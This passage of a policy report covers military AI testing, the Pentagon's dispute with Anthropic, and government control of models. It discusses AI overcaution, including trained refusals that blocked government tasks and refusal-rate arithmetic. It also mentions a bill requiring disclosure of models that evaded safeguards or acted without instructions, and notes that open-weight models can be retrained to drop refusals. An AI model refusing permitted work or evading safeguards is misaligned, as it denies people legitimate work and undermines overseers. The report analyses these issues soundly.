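Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failure and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below p needs a run so long that a system with rate p would complete it without a failure only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

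Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the tester rounds n up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

If the supplier updates the model every month and each update restarts the count of trials, testers need about 100 trials a day to show a failure rate below one in a thousand, and they finish just as the next version arrives. At that pace, showing a rate below one in a million, the threshold for the rarest accidents in the Pentagon's safety standard, would take about 80 years without an update.

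Whether 100 trials a day is a lot depends on the trial. A computer can run a language model through 2,995 multiple-choice questions and mark the answers in minutes. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each summary of an intelligence file, checking 2,995 summaries takes about 1,000 hours. Firing 2,995 live missiles at one a day takes more than eight years.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A programme manager whose system fails on trial 2,600 has a strong reason to argue that the trial was invalid because of a faulty camera or a badly briefed crew. Sometimes that is true, but in a secret programme few people can dispute it.

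The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and 3,000 questions about ten intelligence files provide much less evidence than 3,000 questions that are each about a different file. The trials must resemble real use, and testers must recognise failures. The result is an average over ordinary conditions, so it gives little assurance against an enemy who searches for the one input in a thousand that makes the system fail and uses it every time.

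### Ways to need fewer trials

A simulator can run a million missions overnight, but it can reveal only failures whose causes it includes. If glare from wet roads causes one failure in every 500 real missions but the simulator's roads are always dry, a million simulated missions would not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore have to compare the simulator's predictions with live trials. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one programme's overall test strategy because there were not enough resources for this check. It also found that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two models of enemy threats that US intelligence had validated.

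Testers can also use evidence from earlier versions. If they count each old trial as half a new one, 2,995 trials of the previous version without a failure cut the number needed for the new version to about 1,500. This assumes that the update changed little that affects reliability, but retraining a model on winter footage may make it worse in the desert, and nobody can discover that by reading its weights. DOT&E wants to combine data from company trials, government trials and early use, but it lists a lack of realistic military conditions as one limit of tests done during development.

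Restricting how people use the system can also reduce the number of trials. If an army allows the launcher detector only by day and over open ground, testers can leave out night and forest. The army may also require a person to check every alert. If that person catches 90 percent of the model's errors, a model that errs less than once in 100 is enough to keep harmful errors below one in 1,000, and testing for that rate takes 299 trials instead of 2,995. Testers still have to measure that 90 percent, and the person may miss the same well-made decoys that fool the model. The Patriot crews of 2003 could stop the system from firing, but the army had trained them to trust it.

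The fastest way to collect trials is to field the system and monitor it. Fifty units that each use it 20 times a day reach 2,995 uses within three days. This assumes that users notice and report failures. If they report only one failure in five, the army needs about 15,000 uses without a reported failure to reach the same confidence. Fielding the system also exposes people to its early failures, which may be acceptable for a tool that drafts staff papers but much less so for one that recommends targets.

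### Whether AI faces a lower bar

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI is not being held to the standards that apply to older safety-critical systems. They think a society should decide democratically how much risk it is willing to bear, a limit known as a risk threshold. Nobody has set thresholds for AI in this way. They argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have instead set risk tolerances shaped by a supposed arms race and by speculation about human extinction.

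Engineers traditionally list a system's hazards, set a tolerable rate for each and gather evidence that the system meets those rates. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced these methods with vaguely defined terms, which makes it easier to put AI to military use at lower standards of safety and security. They call this "safety revisionism" and expect a race to the bottom that will harm American security. They propose holding foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, to the same assurance frameworks as other defence systems.

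Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum supports the complaint about vague terms, because it leaves "alignment" undefined. But the older thresholds, such as the one in a million that a committee picked for the military, were less solid than the argument implies. Thresholds are also hard to compare directly. A recognition model that misses four tanks in ten does not have an accident rate of four in ten, because a missed tank may harm nobody on the army's own side.

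Khlaaf and West also criticise AI safety organisations. Tests of whether a model deceives its users or helps someone build a biological weapon address real hazards, but they become a problem when officials treat them as evidence that the model can reliably tell a launcher from a lorry. Given the trial count, the demand for equal treatment means that if testers cannot show that a frequently updated model meets an old threshold, the armed forces should use it only where another safeguard stops its errors from killing people.

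Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, is more concerned with who can check the result. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks points out that the public cannot see inside security agencies, and that the agencies cannot fully see inside their AI systems. In an ordinary secret programme, a few trusted outsiders can ask officials, on the public's behalf, to explain a decision. If the decision rests on a neural network's output, the officials may be unable to explain it. Deeks wants Congress to set stricter rules for the riskiest uses, drawing on how it already oversees covert action.

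Defenders of the present system reply that many people can already scrutinise secret work. Testers with clearances can see the real data. Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, can demand classified records, and committees of Congress can hold closed hearings. Delay can also do harm. In the hypothetical case of the air-defence system at a base under constant attack, three months of extra testing led to about 37 more deaths.

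This reply depends on how many judges there are and how freely they can work. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. Congressional committees have few staff who understand machine learning, and members cannot discuss much of what they hear with outside experts. But committees can still make useful facts public. Much of what the public knows about the state of the Pentagon's test office comes from a GAO review requested by a Senate committee.

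### The test office after the cuts

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 because members suspected they were not hearing the truth about expensive weapons. The armed services run most trials themselves, but DOT&E approves the plans for the most important ones and reports on the results to Congress and the defence secretary. According to CBS News, no weapon system can enter full production without DOT&E's approval.

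In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian posts, calling much of its work "redundant" and "nonessential". He also ended its contractor support within seven days and predicted savings of $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Before the cut, the office had 126 authorised posts according to Military Times and 118 employees according to CBS News, but the breakdown by team in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts.

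The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 over fiscal 2025, partly because it merged entries and dropped programmes that had stopped changing. Even so, programmes per civilian post rose from between two and three to nearly four. Some staff now cover kinds of warfare they have no expertise in, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cuts also removed all but one of the senior civilian posts, and junior analysts will find it harder to tell a general that a system does not work. In a letter of August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted GAO's finding that the senior officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

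The largest gap in oversight is in fast programmes. The Pentagon has a "middle tier" route for prototypes and products that it wants to field within about five years. In February 2026 its operational test office, DOT&E, was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of these programmes, and of classified ones too small to count as major programmes. It also raised the need for more secure rooms where DOT&E can work on classified programmes. The case for secret testing depends on cleared testers, who need such rooms to read the files.

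In its latest results, for fiscal 2025, the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the shortfalls included fielding systems before any realistic trial and testing a version that differed from the one in use. In ten of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office could not give a full verdict because early trials or early fielding had produced too little data.

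It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of decline, because with only 11 systems a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. Reliability and the other qualities that make a system usable in the field were also worse than before, but half the systems it judged for survivability passed, up from 30 percent.

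DOT&E reports that testers need more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It plans to study which skills the test workforce lacks after the recent reductions. It also wants realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems and properly designed user surveys, which are often the only way to measure workload and frustration.

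The Pentagon is less short of testing instructions. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E finished reviewing comments on a draft manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, according to its *Executive Summary*. Another part of the department oversees tests during development and issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It concedes on its website that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

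Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that staff should remove. DOT&E's main powers are in statute, so the memorandum's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. It can waive policy, which includes the manuals and guidebooks that contain most of the detailed advice on testing AI. Some of these requirements may be worth removing, for instance where two offices demand the same trial. But the Pentagon gave the board power to remove tests after DOT&E, the office best placed to object, had lost most of its staff.

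### Written rules in America and Britain

Lugo and Davis tested the Pentagon's software-buying guidance using an invented AI programme that combined camera, radar and signals data to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they used a programme that planned fuel-efficient flights with conventional software. For both programmes, they graded the guidance on each of five tasks as explicit, partial or absent. The tasks were obtaining data, designing tests, securing the software and recording what went into each release, managing updates, and keeping people in control.

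Testing was the only task with explicit guidance for the targeting programme, and the guidance counted as explicit only because of supplementary advice from CDAO. That advice covers how to judge a system whose results vary and how to map the conditions in which it works. A manager who reads only the core instructions might test the AI as they would the flight planner, by checking that a given input always produces the right output.

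A more worrying weakness is that nothing clearly requires a programme to record which data, training settings, weights and other software went into the version in use. If the targeting model recommends a wrong target, investigators without these records may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software fault, poisoned training data or tampering with the weights. They may also be unable to return to a version they trust. Secrecy makes such records more important because outsiders cannot help investigate.

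One person assigned the grades, whichever of Lugo and Davis had worked in defence acquisition, so another expert might have graded some tasks differently. The grades also cover only planning documents, and a programme with poor guidance can have good engineers, or the reverse.

In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that covers military AI from planning to disposal. It gives British programme managers a single document to start from, while their American counterparts have to find several. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety and security, and more senior people must approve the more serious risks. Assessments of individual systems are generally not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry's projects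 comply with the directive.

A British crash also shows that safety paperwork can give false assurance. In 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led a public review, found in 2009 that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Britain then set up a new regulator for military aviation. If the review had been secret, other programmes would have had less chance to learn from it, and the Ministry of Defence would have been under less pressure to change.

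### Safety measures the White House has not published

The armed forces buy versions of models that the public also uses, so checks on those models before release affect military users too. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which a model is covered, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

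Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed measures of hacking ability could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. But it doesn't explain why the public cannot know who gets early access, how the government protects a company's model or what happens after a bad result. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and argued that rules for such important technology should not be both secret and voluntary.

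Secrecy also affects the companies. Developers receive their results only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor notes that they have little means of challenging a decision that their model is covered. A company that does not know why its model did badly will struggle to fix it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that large companies saw the draft while open-source developers were largely left out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

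The administration has been more open about a later agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, so the QinetiQ failure is relevant here.

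Government testers could provide a more independent check, but their independence is in doubt. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An auditor or a government centre can establish how a model behaves before its release, but not how well it will rank targets on a classified network, with secret data and a tired operator.

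### The October 2026 Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon to use its position as a customer to learn more about the models it buys. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

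Companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

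The bill had not become law by early December. If it passes, its reach will depend partly on how officials measure a deal's value. The four frontier agreements of July 2025 each have a ceiling of $200 million, twice the threshold, but the Pentagon had reportedly committed only about $2 million under one of them. A rule based on committed money could miss the companies the senators have in mind. The seven-day limit also leaves a company some room to decide when a problem has become material.

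The reports would go from the companies to the Pentagon. This works for thefts and faults that a company finds in its own laboratory, and it would give military testers a list of known failures to look for. But many of the failures that matter most to the armed forces will happen on classified networks, where the company cannot see them. To get those repaired, the Pentagon would also have to report them to the company's security-cleared engineers and to other units that use the same model.

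## Who decides how a military model may behave

A commercial language model reaches the Pentagon with limits that its developer chose. It may refuse, for example, to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, even to someone who works in biological defence. Developers and customers can set, enforce or remove such limits in several ways, some of which stop working once the model runs on a classified network.

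### Which limits survive on a classified network

Limits that come from training last longest. Training a model to decline certain requests changes its weights, so every copy of the model keeps the refusals. Many developers also run separate software that checks requests and blocks some of them, but this helps a supplier only if the supplier can see the results. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the monitor in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. The monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

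A usage policy is a list of things customers promise not to do. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. On a classified network, the company has to trust the customer to keep the promise, because it cannot see the prompts or shut the model down. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only through press reports, if at all.

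OpenAI places engineers with military units. Engineers in that position might notice a forbidden use, but their job is to help the customer, and secrecy rules limit what they can report.

Either side can also threaten to leave. A supplier that leaves can withhold later versions and technical help, but the copy already on the network keeps running. The customer's threat to take its business elsewhere is equally effective whichever network the model runs on.

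### From the July 2025 agreement to the ultimatum

The Pentagon did not seem worried about Anthropic's usage limits when the two signed a two-year agreement in July 2025. Security officials had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance with those limits in place. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses".

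Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch the strike. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

The disagreement worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did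 not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

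Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

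### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, what a commander could do would depend on which supplier's model was installed. Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer facing an incoming missile would not have time to get a company's approval.

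The weakness of this argument is that the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. The law also leaves a lot unrestricted. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, though many require senior review, so "any lawful use" includes weapons that Anthropic considered too unreliable to sell.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written for AI. Suppose an agency lawfully obtains location records for a million people. If an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits and friends, analysing all the records would take 500 analysts a year, so the agency looks only at people it already suspects. If a model can do the same work for a dollar a person, the agency can profile everyone for $1 million without any change in the law, and people lose the protection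 that the expense of analysis gave them.

A developer also knows some of its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they think unsafe. But Anthropic had reasons beyond engineering for its two limits. It described them as part of its founders' purpose in creating the company, so better test results might not have changed its mind about surveillance.

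These two positions are easier to reconcile than the insults made them seem. A government can decide what its armed forces may do, a company can decline to take part, and the government can then buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but this was difficult because Maven Smart System then depended on Claude. A refusal by the only supplier is close to a veto, at least until a replacement is ready.

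### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in San Francisco and the one under the newer law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

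In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March. The government appealed on 2 April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the Washington case. In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin struck down the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.

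The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that the company could not. The copy of Claude on a Pentagon network does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. She also pointed out that government agencies had since worked with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if they thought the company might sabotage it.

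On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. One instance was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas accepted that the company meant well but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

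The two courts focused on different models. Lin asked whether Anthropic could do anything to a model already in use, and it could not. Katsas considered what the company might train into the next one, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". His concern is reasonable, since Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their release.

Testing each version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a new model wrongly refuses one military request in 5,000, testers who try 3,000 requests have a 55 percent chance of seeing no refusal. The same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was technically no riskier than others. The remaining issue was trust, and at the hearing in May the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic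 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, whose definition is narrower, but the two courts disagreed about free speech. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. This is good evidence about what set off the break, but it does much less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin considered that attempt, while the appeals court did not have to.

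Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", when listed with words such as "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, which does not describe a contractor that openly enforces its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Under the majority's broad reading, the Pentagon could probably designate almost any AI company, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse something.

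Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

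### OpenAI's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". According to The Intercept, the company says the agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The first two restrictions closely resemble the limits over which the Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic.

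The Pentagon may have accepted limits from OpenAI after refusing them from Anthropic because OpenAI's limits forbid only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. Such a clause satisfies "any lawful use" and still lets the company announce a red line. It would also be weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and the White House ordered it in June to update the one on autonomous weapons. Another possible explanation is that Michael trusted OpenAI more. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

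Even less is known about the agreements with eight companies that the Pentagon announced on 1 May. It has not published the contracts. Hegseth's January order covers them, so they presumably permit any lawful use, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google or SpaceX, which now owns xAI, obtained limits like OpenAI's. The "any lawful use" clause matters less to a company such as Oracle, which mainly hosts other developers' models.

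The Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had been moved and the rest was due by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael reported that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision and gave no test results. The move shows that the Pentagon can replace a language model across its secret systems in roughly six months.

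### What the contract files show

Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon and its four suppliers brief each other, according to the contract files The Intercept published on 8 September. The companies' engineers and policy staff also join officers in tabletop exercises, where they discuss how an invented crisis might unfold. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

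The companies also provide "risk forecasting", predictions of what could go wrong with their next models. This is useful because developers see a new model's faults months before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the practice is also a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should judge the risks instead. A supplier that helps the Pentagon decide which risks to worry about can influence what the Pentagon buys without a contract clause.

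The files suggest that the Pentagon also wanted to change how the models behave. One document, an amended OpenAI contract, contains a request for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It is unclear what OpenAI signed, but by the company's own account the Pentagon did make the request.

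The request for a low refusal rate has a sensible purpose, since armed forces ask about explosives, poisons and targets every day and a model trained for the public will refuse many ordinary military questions. But a low refusal rate is a poor requirement for a better model, because it counts good and bad refusals together.

Suppose staff send a model 10,000 requests, 50 of which it should refuse because they are illegal or rest on a dangerous mistake. One model refuses 40 of these and 100 harmless requests, so its refusal rate is 1.4 percent. Another refuses five of the 50 and ten harmless requests, for a rate of 0.15 percent. The second scores far better on the Pentagon's measure and is less annoying to use, but it carries out 45 requests it should have refused, while the first carries out ten. A contract could instead set separate limits on harmless requests refused and harmful requests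 accepted.

Trained refusals are also the only limit set by the supplier that still works by itself on a classified network. If a company removes most of them in training, its red lines depend on the customer keeping its promises. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment might provide some other check. The Google and xAI files contain no such section, but that may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

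### What a small customer can threaten

The Pentagon had little financial leverage over Anthropic. Their July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic could refuse to change its terms because businesses and consumers also paid for its models. A contractor that depends on defence sales could hardly have refused.

A designation is a much bigger threat than a lost contract. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from civilian customers and $100 million from the Pentagon. It believes that accepting a clause would cost it $150 million a year as staff and customers leave in protest. If refusing costs only the Pentagon's business, the company refuses. Now suppose that refusing also brings a 20 percent chance of a designation that scares away 5 percent of its civilian business. That adds an expected loss of $100 million, so refusing costs $200 million and the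 company accepts the clause. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats all revenue as profit.)

Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had reason to give the court a high figure, but even $1 billion would be five times the most it could have earned under the agreement. Hegseth's announcement could have done far more damage if it had stood. Read literally, it would have forced Amazon, which does business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, to drop one of them.

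Defence demand can therefore influence a frontier company in a way largely unrelated to the size of its orders. An airline that disliked Anthropic's terms could only take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also designate the company a danger to the country. In April the D.C. Circuit, reluctant to interfere during a war, refused to suspend the designation after weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. Anthropic still did not give way, but other suppliers watched what happened to it.

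### Whether competition weakens the limits

Michael's first priority after the dispute was to have several models, so that the Pentagon would never again depend on one. Having several protects the armed forces if a supplier fails or falls behind. It also makes a supplier less able to insist on a limit, because the Pentagon needs only one supplier willing to drop that limit. Hegseth made this point when he told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

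If each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping a certain limit, the chance that all of them keep it is 41 percent with four suppliers and 17 percent with eight. In practice, companies watch each other, which can make them more or less likely to keep a limit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI evidently thought it needed to announce red lines of its own. But Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being designated a threat.

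Competition is more likely to improve reliability. A customer with four models can give them the same test and move its work to the one that makes the fewest mistakes. That requires the Pentagon to count harmful errors, which Hegseth's January memorandum did not ask for. Suppliers will compete on whatever the Pentagon measures, which at present seems to favour fast models that rarely refuse.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, weaken suppliers' limits further. The Pentagon's own staff can retrain such a model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot prevent them from downloading later open versions. If the open models from the Pentagon's new suppliers are good enough for military work, a supplier's refusal will matter much less than it did in February 2026, and any limits will have to come from Congress, the courts or the Pentagon.

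## The case for and against state-sponsored AI systems

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned Claude, a risk the government would avoid by owning its models. Some officials and researchers want the United States to move towards such ownership, and a few want a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Several arrangements lie between buying a product and running such a project, and the arguments for state control support some of them much better than others.

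### Degrees of state control

The arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who holds the training data and who decides on release, meaning who may use the model and when. Contracts vary, but the usual pattern is this:

| Arrangement | Weights | Training data | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a finished product | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Funding a military version | Supplier, with a copy on military computers | Supplier's general data, plus military data that the armed forces keep | Armed forces, for their own version |
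| Government-owned computers | Whoever trains the model | Whoever supplies it, stored on government premises | The model's owner, but officials decide what the computers run |
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | Mostly the government | Mostly the government | Government |
| Consortium | Members, under a shared agreement | Members | Members jointly |
| One central project | Government | Government, plus what the companies bring | Government |

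The contractor-run laboratory is largely an American invention. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the Department of Energy owns the site, the computers and the secrets but pays an outside organisation to run the laboratory. That organisation can hire more freely and pay better than the civil service. Sixteen of the department's 17 national laboratories work this way.

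In a consortium, the members pool their money and share the results. SEMATECH, founded in 1987 by 14 American chip companies, received about $100 million a year from DARPA, which its members roughly matched. The companies worked together on manufacturing methods but still competed on the chips they sold. Frontier AI companies would find it harder to separate cooperation from competition, because a model's weights would be both the shared result and the product.

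A central project would need some way to get the companies to take part. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Without nationalising any company, the government could stop everyone else from training a frontier model by taking most of the advanced chips. It is disputed whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

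A government can also buy part of a company. For 2027 the Department of War requested $1 billion for a fund that would take ownership stakes in technologies such as AI hardware, and $20 billion to support loans to strategic companies. A minority shareholder receives part of the profits but can't normally decide when a company releases a model, so a minority stake gives the state much less control than its own laboratory would.

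### France, China and the Genesis Mission

France combines a military version of a commercial model with state-owned computers. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, with a budget of about €300 million a year. The agency develops some software itself and has a classified supercomputer near Paris that is not connected to the internet. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French model developer. The agreement gives the armed forces and several state research bodies access to Mistral's models on computers under French control.

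Mistral also sells to civilian customers, so France gets a commercial model without paying for all its development. The company can't switch off the military's copy. But the supercomputer runs on American Nvidia chips, and €300 million a year would not pay for training a frontier model.

China's armed forces buy from a wide range of suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each. State-owned arms groups and universities with military ties were prominent among the largest winners, but about three-quarters of the suppliers with two or more awards reported no state ownership. The study could not cover secret purchases, where a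 central project would probably be hidden, but the published contracts look much more like ordinary procurement than a Chinese Manhattan Project.

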